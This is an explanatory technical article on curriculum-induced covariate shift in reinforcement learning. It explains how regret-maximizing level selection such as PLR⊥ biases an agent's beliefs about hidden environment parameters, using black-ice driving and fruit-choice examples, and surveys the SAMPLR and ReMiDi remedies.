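# Curriculum-Induced Covariate Shift When Environment Parameters Are Hidden

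## Training on chosen levels when some parameters are hidden

Curriculum-induced covariate shift (CICS) is a bias that can arise when training a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward, if another algorithm chooses the training environments. For example, a self-driving car might train in simulation. Black ice is rare on real roads and the car's camera cannot detect it in advance, but the car drives badly on it, so an algorithm that looks for weaknesses keeps choosing icy roads. After this training, the car drives too slowly on dry roads.

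Choosing training environments by difficulty changes how often each kind of environment appears. When the agent cannot tell the kinds apart, its best guess about which one it is in depends on those frequencies, so it can learn a policy that is optimal for the curriculum but wrong for the frequencies in the real world.

The name dates from a deep reinforcement learning workshop at NeurIPS 2021, where Jiang, Dennis and colleagues described the bias and proposed a correction, SAMPLR, in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty in Unsupervised Environment Design*. In the full paper, published a year later as *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) used the example of the icy road, worked out when the shift is harmful, and tested the correction on a simulated car.

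### Levels, teacher and student

The formal setting extends a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything. A POMDP consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, a function that turns a state into an observation, a reward for each state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) added a set Θ of free parameters on which the next-state probabilities also depend. This *underspecified* POMDP describes a family of environments, and each setting θ of the parameters gives one fully specified environment, called a level. For example, θ might hold the positions of the walls in a maze or record which stretches of a road have ice.

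The agent receives observations rather than θ itself. These reveal some parameters (a wall comes into view) but not others (ice looks like asphalt). Its history τ is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. Its policy π is a rule that gives each action a probability after each history, and the expected return V^θ(π) is the average discounted sum of rewards that π collects on level θ. Researchers deliberately left θ out of the observation because they devised the model to study how an agent copes with a level whose parameters it does not know (Jiang, 2023, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*).

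Dennis and colleagues also coined the name unsupervised environment design (UED) for the task of choosing levels automatically. UED is a game between a student, the agent that learns, and a teacher, the algorithm that picks θ. The student maximizes its expected return, while the teacher maximizes a score that depends on the student's current policy.

What should that score be? A teacher that simply minimizes the student's reward has an easy way to win, and in the maze example of Dennis and colleagues it puts the goal where no path leads. Nobody learns anything from such a maze. They therefore had the teacher maximize regret, which is how much less the student earns on a level than the best policy for that level would:

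Regret^θ(π) = max over π* of V^θ(π*) − V^θ(π)

Regret is zero on an impossible level because even the best policy fails there. It is also zero on a level the student has mastered. That leaves the teacher with levels that some policy can do well on but this student cannot yet.

A student facing such a teacher has reason to keep its largest regret small. The statistician Leonard Savage had already proposed minimax regret as a rule for decisions without known probabilities. Under this rule, one chooses the option whose largest regret is lowest. Jiang illustrates it with an ice cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. The table gives the vendor's profit in dollars, the average profit if all three kinds of weather are equally likely, and the largest regret.

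| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 200 |

The medium order earns the most on average. The large order has the smallest maximum regret, 200 dollars, which occurs on a warm day, when it brings in 300 dollars and a medium order would have brought in 500. The last column does not depend on how often each kind of weather occurs. In a town where nine days in ten are cold and the rest are split evenly between warm and hot, the large order averages 142.50 dollars and the small one 242.50. The large order is still the minimax-regret choice there, because its largest regret is still 200 dollars.

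A theorem links the game to the rule. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, then the student follows a minimax regret policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) restates this result with the same condition. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

### How PLR⊥ picks its levels

The teacher that matters most for CICS is Robust Prioritized Level Replay, or PLR⊥, which comes from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. It does not construct difficult levels. It samples at random and keeps the ones that look useful. Each episode goes one of two ways, depending on a replay probability p:

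1. With probability 1 − p, the teacher draws a new level from the true distribution P̄(θ), which is how often each parameter setting occurs where the agent will work. The student plays one episode on it and learns nothing from it: its policy stays as it was.
2. The teacher computes a score from that episode, an estimate of the student's regret on the level.
3. If the buffer of stored levels holds fewer than K, the new level goes in. If the buffer is full, the newcomer has to outscore the stored level that the teacher is least likely to replay, and then takes its place.
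4. With probability p, the teacher picks a level from the buffer instead of drawing a new one. The student plays it and trains on the episode, and the teacher refreshes the score.

In the 2022 driving experiment, Jiang and colleagues set p to 0.5 and K to 500. In their other task, where the agent crosses a series of rooms and then must eat the right fruit, they set p to 0.95 and K to 4,000. Step 4 favors levels with high scores and levels with old scores, since a score goes out of date as the student improves. In the driving task, the age of the score carried 70 percent of the weight, so a level's regret had more effect on whether it entered the buffer than on how often the student saw it afterwards.

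The score needs some care, because true regret requires the best policy for each level and in complex environments nobody has it. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) lists the usual substitutes, and the one in both experiments above is positive value loss. While it trains, the student maintains a prediction of the return still to come. At each step k, the error δₖ is the amount by which the reward plus the next prediction exceeds the current prediction, so a positive error means that things went better than the student's estimate. Positive value loss adds up these errors from each step onward, discounts the later ones, sets negative sums to zero and averages over the T steps of the episode:

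score = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ , 0 )

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the sum effectively reaches. For three steps with errors +2, −1 and +1, and with γλ = 0.9, the sums are 1.91 from the first step, −0.1 from the second and 1 from the third. The negative sum counts as zero, and the score is the average of the three, 0.97.

This is a rough stand-in for regret. Jiang and colleagues (2021) call it highly biased because the prediction depends on the student's current policy, which may be far from the best one. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current approximations fail to identify the challenging levels, and that the problem worsens as the environment gets larger. "Regret-maximizing" therefore describes PLR⊥'s goal better than it describes the levels that end up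 in the buffer.

In step 1, the student plays an episode on a new level but doesn't train on it. The original version of the method, PLR, did train on new levels, and Jiang and colleagues showed that this weakens the guarantee. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret can exceed the best achievable value by up to 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 0.1 when p = 0.95. When p = 0.5, it can be as large as 1, the whole range of returns, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Dropping the updates on new levels removes this term. Consistent with the theory, the student in their maze and car-racing experiments generalized better without those updates, despite training on less data.

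The four steps change how often ice appears in the training data. The teacher draws every new level from the true distribution P̄(θ), but the student trains only in step 4, on levels that survived the selection. The curriculum distribution P(θ), meaning how often each setting occurs in the training data, therefore differs from P̄(θ) only because of selection.

Suppose that 5 percent of levels are icy, and that the teacher draws 10,000 levels to fill a buffer of 500. If 200 of the 500 icy levels and 300 of the 9,500 dry ones score high enough to stay, ice makes up 40 percent of the buffer, eight times its true share, even though the level generator hasn't changed. The scores could also favor dry levels, in which case the student would meet less ice in training than on the road.

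Domain randomization draws levels from a fixed distribution regardless of how the student is doing, which amounts to a teacher that gives every level the same score. If that distribution is the true one, CICS cannot arise. But Dennis and colleagues describe domain randomization as uniform sampling, and a uniform draw between "ice" and "no ice" would make half the roads icy, whatever the true share. Most training also goes to common levels. If one level in twenty has ice, the student drives nineteen dry roads for each icy one, long after it has stopped learning anything from the dry ones.

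### Covariate shift, beliefs and what stays unknown

Covariate shift is an older idea from supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a label y from inputs x, the covariates. It occurs when the distribution of x differs between training and use but the relation between x and y stays the same. A common cause is selecting training examples by their inputs. The shift is often harmless. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a correctly specified model, one that can express the true relation, still makes the best predictions given enough data, whereas an over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of the input space. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the same condition but also requires the shift to be well behaved. The standard remedy, which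 *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) examines, is to weight each training example by the ratio of its density in use to its density in training.

Jiang and colleagues named CICS by analogy with covariate shift in supervised learning, and they class it as a form of sample-selection bias. The analogy is imperfect because a supervised model receives as input the variable used to select its examples, whereas the student does not observe the ice. A larger or more flexible network therefore won't correct the student's bias.

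The student can infer an unseen parameter θ from its history τ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of θ given τ is proportional to the prior probability of θ times the probability of τ on a level with that θ.

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(τ | θ) · P(θ)

Suppose the wheels slip slightly at the start of a drive on 60 percent of icy roads and 10 percent of dry ones. If 5 percent of roads are icy, the probability of ice after a slip is (0.6 × 0.05)/(0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.03/0.125, or 24 percent. If 40 percent are icy, as in the buffer above, the same slip gives a probability of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.06), or 80 percent, even though the physics hasn't changed.

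More training can remove some of a student's uncertainty. A student that has never skidded can learn how the car handles on ice from enough icy episodes, but no number of episodes will let it know whether the next stretch of today's road is icy. Jiang and colleagues call parameters such as the presence of ice *aleatoric*, a term engineers use for uncertainty that remains however much data one collects. These are hidden parameters, θ′, whose values the student cannot determine from the history.

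Their driving task illustrates the difference. The simulator draws each track's ice rate q from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, whose mean is 1/16, and then puts ice on each tile independently with probability q. After 20 tiles, 4 of them icy, Bayes' rule raises the expected rate to (1 + 4)/(16 + 20), or about 14 percent. The tiles seen so far give information about this track's ice rate, but whether the next tile is icy is still random.

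Whether a parameter is hidden can change over time. Once the car has slid across a tile, the history reveals how slippery that tile is. A parameter may also stay hidden because measuring it is impractical. A driver could stop every few metres to test the surface by hand, but the trip would take too long.

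## How a curriculum changes what the agent believes

After a history τ, the student has to choose how to act for the rest of the episode without knowing for certain which level it is on. Let Ṽ(π | τ, θ) be the return it can expect from that point if it follows policy π and the level is θ. The value of π after τ is the average of these returns over all levels, weighted by the probability of each level given τ:

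V̄(π | τ) = Σ_θ P̄(θ | τ) · Ṽ(π | τ, θ)

The bar marks quantities that depend on the true distribution. Expanding P̄(θ | τ) by Bayes' rule gives the central equation of the 2022 paper by Jiang and colleagues:

V̄(π | τ) ∝ Σ_θ P̄(θ) · P̃(τ | θ) · Ṽ(π | τ, θ)

Each term is the product of how common a level is, how likely that level was to produce this history, and how well the policy would do on it from here. The equation omits the overall probability of τ, which is the same for every policy and so does not affect which one is best. The tildes mark the two factors that take the level as given, so they do not depend on how often it occurs. Under a curriculum, P(θ) replaces P̄(θ) and the other two factors do not change. The student can therefore learn the wrong values even when the simulator's physics and rewards are correct.

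The effect is easy to calculate when there are only two kinds of level, icy and dry. In the earlier example, 5 percent of roads are icy but the buffer holds 40 percent, so the odds of ice rise from 1:19 to 2:3, a factor of about 12.7. Bayes' rule then multiplies these odds by a number that depends only on the history, so the student's odds of ice are about 12.7 times too high after every history. Strong evidence against ice can push the odds so low that this factor hardly matters.

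### When the history settles the matter

Suppose that the history rules out every level except one, θ*. Then P̃(τ | θ) is zero for all the others, only one term of the sum is left, and the value of the policy is Ṽ(π | τ, θ*), however common or rare θ* is. A curriculum can change the frequencies as much as it likes without affecting the student's decision here. (In their derivation, Jiang and colleagues set the probability of τ on θ* to 1. That is stronger than necessary, since in a random environment even the right level rarely produces one particular history with certainty. The probability only has to be above zero.)

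The argument also needs the two distributions to share support, meaning that every level possible under one is possible under the other. If the curriculum never includes θ*, the θ* term drops out of the student's sum, and nothing in training prepares the student for that level. Extra levels can also cause problems. Suppose only ice makes the wheels slip on the real roads. If the curriculum also contained oil spills, which never occur on those roads, the student would be unsure whether a slip was caused by ice or oil.

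When the history is consistent with several levels, some parameters remain uncertain. Jiang and colleagues call these "aleatoric parameters for the history". Whether a parameter is hidden therefore depends on the history, so the simulator's list of settings isn't enough to identify the hidden ones. The history depends in turn on how the student behaves. For example, a student that always drives slowly may never learn how the car would handle on the same road at high speed.

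### When a wrong belief changes the action

A student can hold a badly wrong belief and still do the right thing. Jiang and colleagues count a shift as a problem only if, for some history, the best policy under the curriculum differs from the best policy under the true distribution:

argmax_π V(π | τ) ≠ argmax_π V̄(π | τ)

In a hypothetical example, driving fast earns 10 points on a dry road and loses 40 on an icy one, while driving slowly earns 6 on either. If b is the probability of ice, driving fast has an expected payoff of 10(1 − b) − 40b, which exceeds 6 as long as b is below 8 percent.

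As before, the wheels slip early in the drive on 60 percent of icy roads and 10 percent of dry ones, and the student then chooses its speed.

| Start of the drive | Belief in ice, 5% of roads icy | Best speed | Belief in ice, 40% of roads icy | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 24% | Slow | 80% | Slow |
| No slip | 2.3% | Fast | 22.9% | Slow |

After a slip, the curriculum raises the student's belief from 24 to 80 percent, but this doesn't change how the student drives, because both beliefs call for driving slowly. When the wheels don't slip, the belief is off by only about 20 percentage points, but this smaller error lowers the student's average score because it pushes the belief above 8 percent, the threshold for driving slowly, and seven in eight drives on the real roads begin without a slip. The student trained on the curriculum always drives slowly and averages 6 points, while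 a student trained on the true distribution drives fast unless the wheels slip and averages 8.5.

With these payoffs, any share of icy roads between about 1.4 and 16.4 percent leads to the same policy as the true 5 percent, so a teacher could triple the amount of ice without changing any decision. Below 1.4 percent, the student would drive fast even after a slip. How much a curriculum can be biased without changing the policy depends on the payoffs as well as the beliefs. In a task with many different decisions, at least one is more likely to be near the threshold where it would change.

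The bias can also be harmless when the student can get information for a small penalty. Suppose there is no early slip, but the student can test the brakes before setting off, which reveals for certain whether the road is icy. With 5 percent ice, the best score is 7.5 without the test and 9.8 minus the testing penalty with it. With 40 percent ice, the best scores are 6 and 8.4 minus the penalty. If the penalty is less than 2.3 points, both students take the test and then drive identically. If it is more than 2.4, neither takes the test, the ice stays hidden, and they drive at different speeds.

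### How slowly evidence corrects the belief

So far each road has been either icy or dry. In the driving task, the student can instead learn a track's ice rate as it drives. The true rate, as before, follows Beta(1, 15), with a mean of 6.25 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that a curriculum shifts this distribution to Beta(4, 4), with a mean of 50 percent. After N₊ icy and N₋ dry tiles, a Beta(α, β) prior becomes Beta(α + N₊, β + N₋). After n dry tiles in a row, the probability that the next one is icy is therefore 1/(16 + n) under the true distribution and 4/(8 + n) under the curriculum.

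| Dry tiles in a row | True distribution | Curriculum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 50% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 3.8% | 22% | 5.8 |
| 43 | 1.7% | 7.8% | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 3.7% | 4.3 |

After ten dry tiles, the curriculum student's belief is still far from correct. After a hundred, it has fallen to 3.7 percent, which is still more than four times the correct value, and with further dry tiles that ratio approaches four from above. The gap in percentage points does shrink toward zero, so the student eventually makes the right decision. If the earlier payoffs applied to each tile separately, a student with the true prior would drive fast from the start, while the curriculum student would drive slowly until it had passed 43 dry tiles. This caution would lower its payoff on the good roads that make up most of the true distribution.

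The speed of the correction depends on how varied the curriculum is, not only on how much ice it contains. A Beta(4, 4) prior has the same weight as eight tiles already seen, four of them icy. Beta(40, 40) has the same mean of 50 percent but the weight of 80 tiles, and a student with that prior would still put the chance of ice at 22 percent after 100 dry tiles. At the extreme, every training track has ice on each tile with probability one half, independently of the rest. Earlier tiles then carry no information about later ones, so the belief stays at 50 percent however many tiles the student sees. Every pattern of ice is still possible in that curriculum, so sharing support with the true distribution does not guarantee that evidence will eventually correct the student.

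A curriculum can also contain too little ice, as it did for PLR⊥ in the 2022 driving experiment. The student is then too confident and makes its mistakes on icy tracks instead of dry ones. Suppose the curriculum's ice rate follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which averages 1 percent. After 4 icy tiles in the first 20, the student estimates the chance of ice on the next tile at 4.2 percent, when the correct figure is about 14 percent. With the payoffs above, it doesn't slow down when it should.

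This correction requires memory. A student that sees only the current camera image cannot count the tiles it has already crossed. When every tile looks dry, it can do no better than assume the average ice rate of its training data, so it makes the same error on the thousandth tile as on the first. The policy network that Jiang and colleagues describe for the driving task has no recurrent layer, the component that carries information from one step to the next. Its input is a single image, although the image includes a dashboard with the latest action and the return, which gives the network some information about the past. Their agent for the fruit-choice task does have a recurrent layer, an LSTM.

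### How a network comes to act on a prior

The prior affects the trained network's behavior through averaging, even though the network contains no table of probabilities for ice and is not explicitly trained to apply Bayes' rule. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely after a history τ if that action has led to better returns than the alternatives, averaged over the episodes that share the history. These episodes come from different levels θ, in proportion to P(θ) · P̃(τ | θ).

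In 1,000 training drives under the curriculum with 40 percent ice, 700 begin without a slip, 160 of them on icy roads and 540 on dry ones. Driving fast in all 700 would gain 5,400 points on the dry roads and lose 6,400 on the icy ones, an average of −1.4, compared with 6 for driving slowly. In 1,000 drives from the true distribution, 875 begin without a slip, only 20 of them on ice, and driving fast averages 8.9. The network learns which action has the higher average score after "no slip", so it learns to drive slowly under the curriculum and fast under the true distribution. An agent that started with a prior of 40 percent or 5 percent ice, respectively, updated it correctly and chose the best action would do the same.

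This equivalence holds on histories that occur often, for a network flexible enough to represent the best policy and trained enough to find it. After rare histories, a real network extrapolates from similar ones and may not behave like any consistent Bayesian. The curriculum also changes during training, so there isn't one fixed P(θ) for the network to learn. Jiang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining P(θ) as the curriculum distribution at equilibrium. In practice, recent levels probably influence the network more than early ones, since later updates can overwrite earlier learning.

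An observer can infer the implicit prior only roughly. If the student drives slowly even when the wheels haven't slipped, it acts as though more than about 16 percent of roads were icy, but the observer can't tell from this whether the figure is 20 percent or 60 percent.

The same reasoning applies to Bayes-adaptive methods, which train an agent to infer over several episodes which environment it faces and to act to reduce its uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues point out that a biased training distribution over hidden parameters would bias this agent's uncertainty estimates too. A better inference procedure does not correct this bias, because the agent still starts from the wrong frequencies.

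### Problems that resemble it

If a kind of level never appears in training, the student may fail on it even when it can see what it is facing. A driver that has never trained in fog can recognize fog and still not know how fast to go. Adding foggy levels fixes this, whereas in the black-ice case the student has already trained on both kinds of road and only their proportions are wrong. Jiang and colleagues rule out missing levels by assuming shared support, but PLR⊥ does not enforce that assumption. If icy roads outscore all dry ones and fill the buffer, dry roads drop out of training until the student becomes so bad at them that newly drawn ones score high enough to get back in.

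Other curricula choose goals, such as the position to which a robot arm must move an object. They can drastically change how often each goal appears, but the agent observes its goal, so it knows that parameter from the first step. Jiang and colleagues conclude that CICS does not occur in this setting. An agent may still perform worse on goals it has rarely practiced, because its network has trained on less data for them, but it won't mistake one goal for another. Their conclusion covers only the goal. If a teacher selects whole levels by regret, and a level includes hidden friction as well as a visible goal, the distribution of friction can still shift.

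A changing curriculum can also damage the network's ability to learn. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) call the change in the mix of levels during training "curriculum-induced distribution shift". Despite the similar name, CICS is a different shift, between the levels in training and those in deployment. The researchers trained agents for two billion steps on Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics puzzles, with an adaptive curriculum from PLR, the original version of level replay. The networks' parameters kept growing. On the most complex puzzles, the agents' predictions also became worse at ranking situations from good to bad, and their internal representations became less varied.

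To test whether these symptoms mattered, Obando-Ceron and colleagues kept the rule for choosing levels and changed the learner. They capped the size of the parameters in the value-predicting network and had it predict probabilities over ranges of returns instead of a single number. Agents solved more puzzles under both adaptive curricula and domain randomization. The gain under domain randomization distinguishes instability from CICS, because the mix of levels never shifts there. CICS most reliably affects a stable, fully trained student, because that student fits the biased frequencies best. The evidence on instability comes from one environment and one training algorithm, PPO, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not claim to have shown which symptom causes the poor performance.

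The two problems can interact. PLR scores levels using the student's value predictions, and in the Kinetix experiments the same rule produced lower scores for the repaired learners. Two students with the same teacher can therefore train on different levels, and if those levels contain hidden parameters, the students may end up with different implicit priors.

### Where it fits among distribution shifts

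*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by what changes and when. Five things can change: the distribution of starting states, how states produce observations, how the agent's hardware or software carries out its policy, the dynamics, and the rewards. The change can occur between training and evaluation, during interaction, or both. The taxonomy has no category for curricula, but CICS can fit into it with some interpretation.

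The hidden parameter determines what changes. Wibowo and colleagues classify different maze layouts as changes in the starting state and different friction coefficients as changes in the dynamics. Black ice, a layout of slippery tiles fixed before the drive begins, could be classified as either. A hidden rule about which fruit earns the reward would be a change in the rewards. Classified by timing, CICS is a difference between training and evaluation. If the change in the curriculum during training also counts, CICS falls into the combined category, along with NPDR, which repeatedly updates its simulator's physical parameters during training and then tests the finished policy on a real pendulum without further learning.

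It is debatable whether the changing curriculum counts as a shift. In the taxonomy, obstacles that move by a fixed rule are not a shift, because the rule stays the same even though the observations vary. A teacher that follows a fixed scoring rule could be exempt for the same reason, in which case the only shift would be the difference between training and evaluation.

The taxonomy does not sort shifts by whether the agent can see what changed, so rearranged walls and rearranged ice can receive the same label, even though a student that sees the walls but not the ice can be misled only by the ice. Wibowo and colleagues give a separate example of a shift that can go unnoticed when part of the interaction is hidden. An agent starts on the left 70 percent of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. After the shift, it starts on the left only 30 percent of the time, but the camera image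 is mirrored, so it still sees "left" 70 percent of the time. The change may become apparent only once the agent moves.

A developer checking a simulator against real roads has the same difficulty with black ice. Camera images taken before the car moves would match perfectly whether 5 percent of roads were icy, as in the true distribution, or 40 percent, as in the curriculum. The difference would show up once the car was moving, because the wheels would slip on 12.5 percent of drives under the true distribution and 30 percent under the curriculum.

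## What a regret-maximizing teacher does with a hidden parameter

In the examples so far, the share of ice in the curriculum was assumed. If the teacher maximizes regret and training reaches equilibrium, the rewards determine that share. The fruit-choice task of Jiang and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. At the end of each level, the agent eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent cannot see which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana, and 0 for the wrong fruit. In the full task, the agent first has to cross up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, but the calculation covers only the final choice.

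If apple is correct with probability q, always choosing apple earns 3q on average and always choosing banana earns 10(1 − q). Apple is better only when q exceeds 10/13, or about 77 percent.

### The equilibrium of the fruit-choice game

Suppose the student picks banana with probability b. On a level where apple is correct, the best policy earns 3 and the student earns 3(1 − b), so its regret is 3b. On a level where banana is correct, its regret is 10(1 − b). Picking banana more often raises the first figure and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

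3b = 10(1 − b), which gives b = 10/13

The minimax-regret student therefore picks banana 10 times in 13, and its regret is 30/13, about 2.31, on both kinds of level. Always picking banana gives a worst-case regret of 3, and always picking apple gives 10.

The teacher controls P, the share of training levels on which apple is correct. If P is below 10/13, the student's best reply is always banana, and its average regret is 3P. If P is above 10/13, the best reply is always apple, and the average regret is 10(1 − P). Regret is therefore highest at P = 10/13, where every mix of apple and banana earns the student the same amount. The student keeps eating banana 10/13 of the time only because any other mix would give the teacher a reason to change P. If the student ate banana more often, for example, the teacher could raise its regret by making apple correct more often.

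The calculation doesn't use the true probability q. The equilibrium teacher sets the hidden parameter to the frequency at which the student's decision is closest, whatever the real frequency is. The same happens with the earlier driving payoffs (10 for driving fast on a dry road, −40 on ice, 6 for driving slowly) if no early slip reveals the ice. The teacher puts ice on 8 percent of roads, the threshold found earlier, and the student drives fast on only 8 percent of its drives. If 5 percent of roads are really icy, the shift of three percentage points loses most of the benefit of driving fast, since this student averages 6.12 points and always driving fast would average 7.5.

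In the fruit game, the minimax-regret student earns (100 − 91q)/13 on average.

| True probability that apple is correct | Best choice | Its average return | Minimax-regret student | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Banana | 7.00 | 5.59 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | Banana | 5.00 | 4.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | Banana | 3.00 | 2.79 | 0.21 |
| 10/13 | Either | 2.31 | 2.31 | 0 |
| 0.99 | Apple | 2.97 | 0.76 | 2.21 |

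At 0.7, the value in the main experiment, the loss is small. At 0.99 the loss is severe, because the student still eats banana 10 times in 13 even though apple is almost always correct.

### Why training can show the opposite pattern

In the table, the shortfall is zero at q = 10/13 and grows as q moves away in either direction. Jiang and colleagues report the reverse for agents trained with q at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, where the harm to PLR⊥ shrank as q moved away from 10/13.

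The table describes an equilibrium, but the training runs did not settle into one. The correct fruit in PLR⊥'s training levels kept switching, which can happen through a simple cycle. While the student prefers banana, its regret is highest on levels where apple is correct, so a regret-seeking teacher collects those. Once they make up more than 10/13 of training, the student does better with apple and switches its preference. Its regret is then highest on levels where banana is correct, so the teacher starts collecting those instead. The final network's preference therefore depends on when training stops.

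How easily the teacher can reverse the student's preference depends on q, because PLR⊥ can shift the true frequencies only by selection. To pass the threshold of 10/13, selection has to raise the odds of apple by a factor of about 1.4 at q = 0.7 and 7.8 at q = 0.3. Jiang and colleagues give the same explanation, that smaller shifts are enough to flip the policy when q is near 10/13.

However, preferring the wrong fruit loses less return when q is near 10/13. A student that always eats the apple loses 0.9 of a possible 3.0 at q = 0.7, but 6.1 of a possible 7.0 at q = 0.3. So the harm near 10/13 probably comes only partly from eating the wrong fruit. At q = 0.7, domain randomization levelled off at a return of about 1.0, and PLR⊥'s student did worse. A student that always reached the last room and ate the apple would earn 2.1, so PLR⊥'s student must also have failed to finish many levels. This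 fits Jiang and colleagues' view that the switching makes learning harder in general.

### Regret that no policy can remove

At equilibrium the student still has an irreducible regret of 2.31, which more training will not lower. The best policy for an apple level is to always eat the apple, and for a banana level it is to always eat the banana, but no student can match both when the levels look the same.

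Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, separate it from the rest with an identity. Let Λ be any distribution over levels, and consider only policies that cannot see the hidden parameter. Then

expected regret of π = (best average return on Λ − average return of π on Λ) + smallest expected regret that any policy can have on Λ

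The first part is the student's shortfall, which training can remove. The second is irreducible and depends on Λ but not on π. With q = 0.7, the minimax-regret student's regret of 2.31 divides into a shortfall of 0.21 and irreducible regret of 2.10. With q = 0.99, the same total divides into 2.21 and 0.10.

The identity also explains the teacher's choice of P. A student that replies optimally has no shortfall on the teacher's distribution, so all its remaining regret there is irreducible. The teacher therefore ends up at the frequency that maximizes the student's regret from not knowing the answer.

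Abdel Sadek and colleagues also bound how much return such a student can lose in deployment. They define the irreducible regret gap as the minimax regret minus the irreducible regret on the deployment distribution. A policy within ε of minimax regret can fall short of the best average return by at most ε plus this gap. In the fruit game, the gap is 2.31 − 2.10 = 0.21 at q = 0.7 and 2.21 at q = 0.99. These equal the shortfalls in the table, so the bound can't be tightened in general. The largest losses therefore occur where the hidden parameter is nearly predictable, because a student could do almost perfectly there but the minimax regret objective doesn't train it to.

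### Regret stagnation

Irreducible regret can also keep the teacher away from levels on which the student could still improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with T-mazes, short corridors that end in a choice between left and right. The student cannot see which side the goal is on, and it earns +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. A student that guesses at random earns zero on average, so its regret is 1 whichever side the goal is on. The teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where the student can find the goal by exploring. The reward in these is at most 0.9, so regret on them never exceeds 0.9 and stays below the regret on T-mazes.

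At equilibrium, the teacher picks each T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze. The T-mazes keep the highest regret even though the student has nothing more to learn from them. A student that cannot solve any ordinary maze still satisfies minimax regret, because its regret on those mazes is 0.9, below the maximum of 1. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Slowing the teacher or forcing it to vary its choices more would delay the problem, but in their view it would not remove the cause, which is that regret can be high even when there is nothing to learn.

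Stagnation is a different failure from the biased beliefs in the fruit game. The student recognizes an ordinary maze but hasn't practiced on it, like the driver who has never trained in fog. Beukman and colleagues point out that SAMPLR assumes shared support, which a teacher can violate by choosing only levels with irreducible regret.

### BLP and ReMiDi

Their remedy is a stricter criterion, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP), which requires solving a series of games. The first is the ordinary minimax-regret game, which in the example produces a student that guesses in T-mazes. The second removes the levels the first teacher used and lets a new teacher maximize regret over the rest. The student must keep its behavior after any history that can occur on the removed levels, but may change it after other histories. It now learns the ordinary mazes, because they look different from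 T-mazes. Further rounds follow until every level has been used by some teacher.

No round changes what the student does on earlier levels, so the final policy still satisfies minimax regret. Each round also lowers the worst regret on the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged. That regret may not be the lowest possible, because when a level starts out looking like a T-maze, the student follows the behavior already fixed for T-mazes.

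Applying minimax regret afresh after every history can increase worst-case regret, as Beukman and colleagues show with a bet. An agent is on one of two levels, A or B, and sees a clue that is right 99 percent of the time. It must then bet 100 dollars on which level it is on. An agent that plans ahead to follow the clue wins 98 dollars on average on either level, so its regret is 2. An agent that recalculates after seeing the clue finds that both levels are still possible. Because minimax regret assigns them no probabilities, the agent bets on each half the time, and its worst-case regret rises to 100.

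ReMiDi, the algorithm designed to achieve BLP, runs PLR⊥ with several buffers in turn. After a set number of iterations, it starts a new buffer and tests each candidate level by playing the student's actions on the levels stored earlier. If the observations match those of an earlier level throughout, ReMiDi excludes the candidate from the new buffer. If they match only partly, the student trains only on the part that differs.

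Beukman and colleagues compared PLR⊥ and ReMiDi on tasks that they built to contain irreducible regret. In one, the student pulls one of 64 levers. On half of the randomly generated levels, it can see which lever is correct, and the reward is +1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. On the rest, the correct lever is hidden and the rewards are +10 and −10. Guessing among hidden levers leaves a regret of about 19.7, while regret with a visible answer is at most 2, so PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. Both methods then found the hidden lever about 1 time in 64, the best possible rate. Both students satisfied minimax regret, but when the answer was visible, ReMiDi's always pulled the right lever and PLR⊥'s failed.

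The maze results were similar. PLR⊥ trained almost exclusively on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, where ReMiDi did better. In a variant where the teacher could blindfold the student, PLR⊥ nearly always did, yet its student solved many of the test mazes. The differences were largest for four simulated robots learning to walk, whose training also offered levels where the robot guesses an arbitrary action for a reward of plus or minus 10,000. The table gives the average return for walking over ten runs.

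| Robot | PLR⊥ | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

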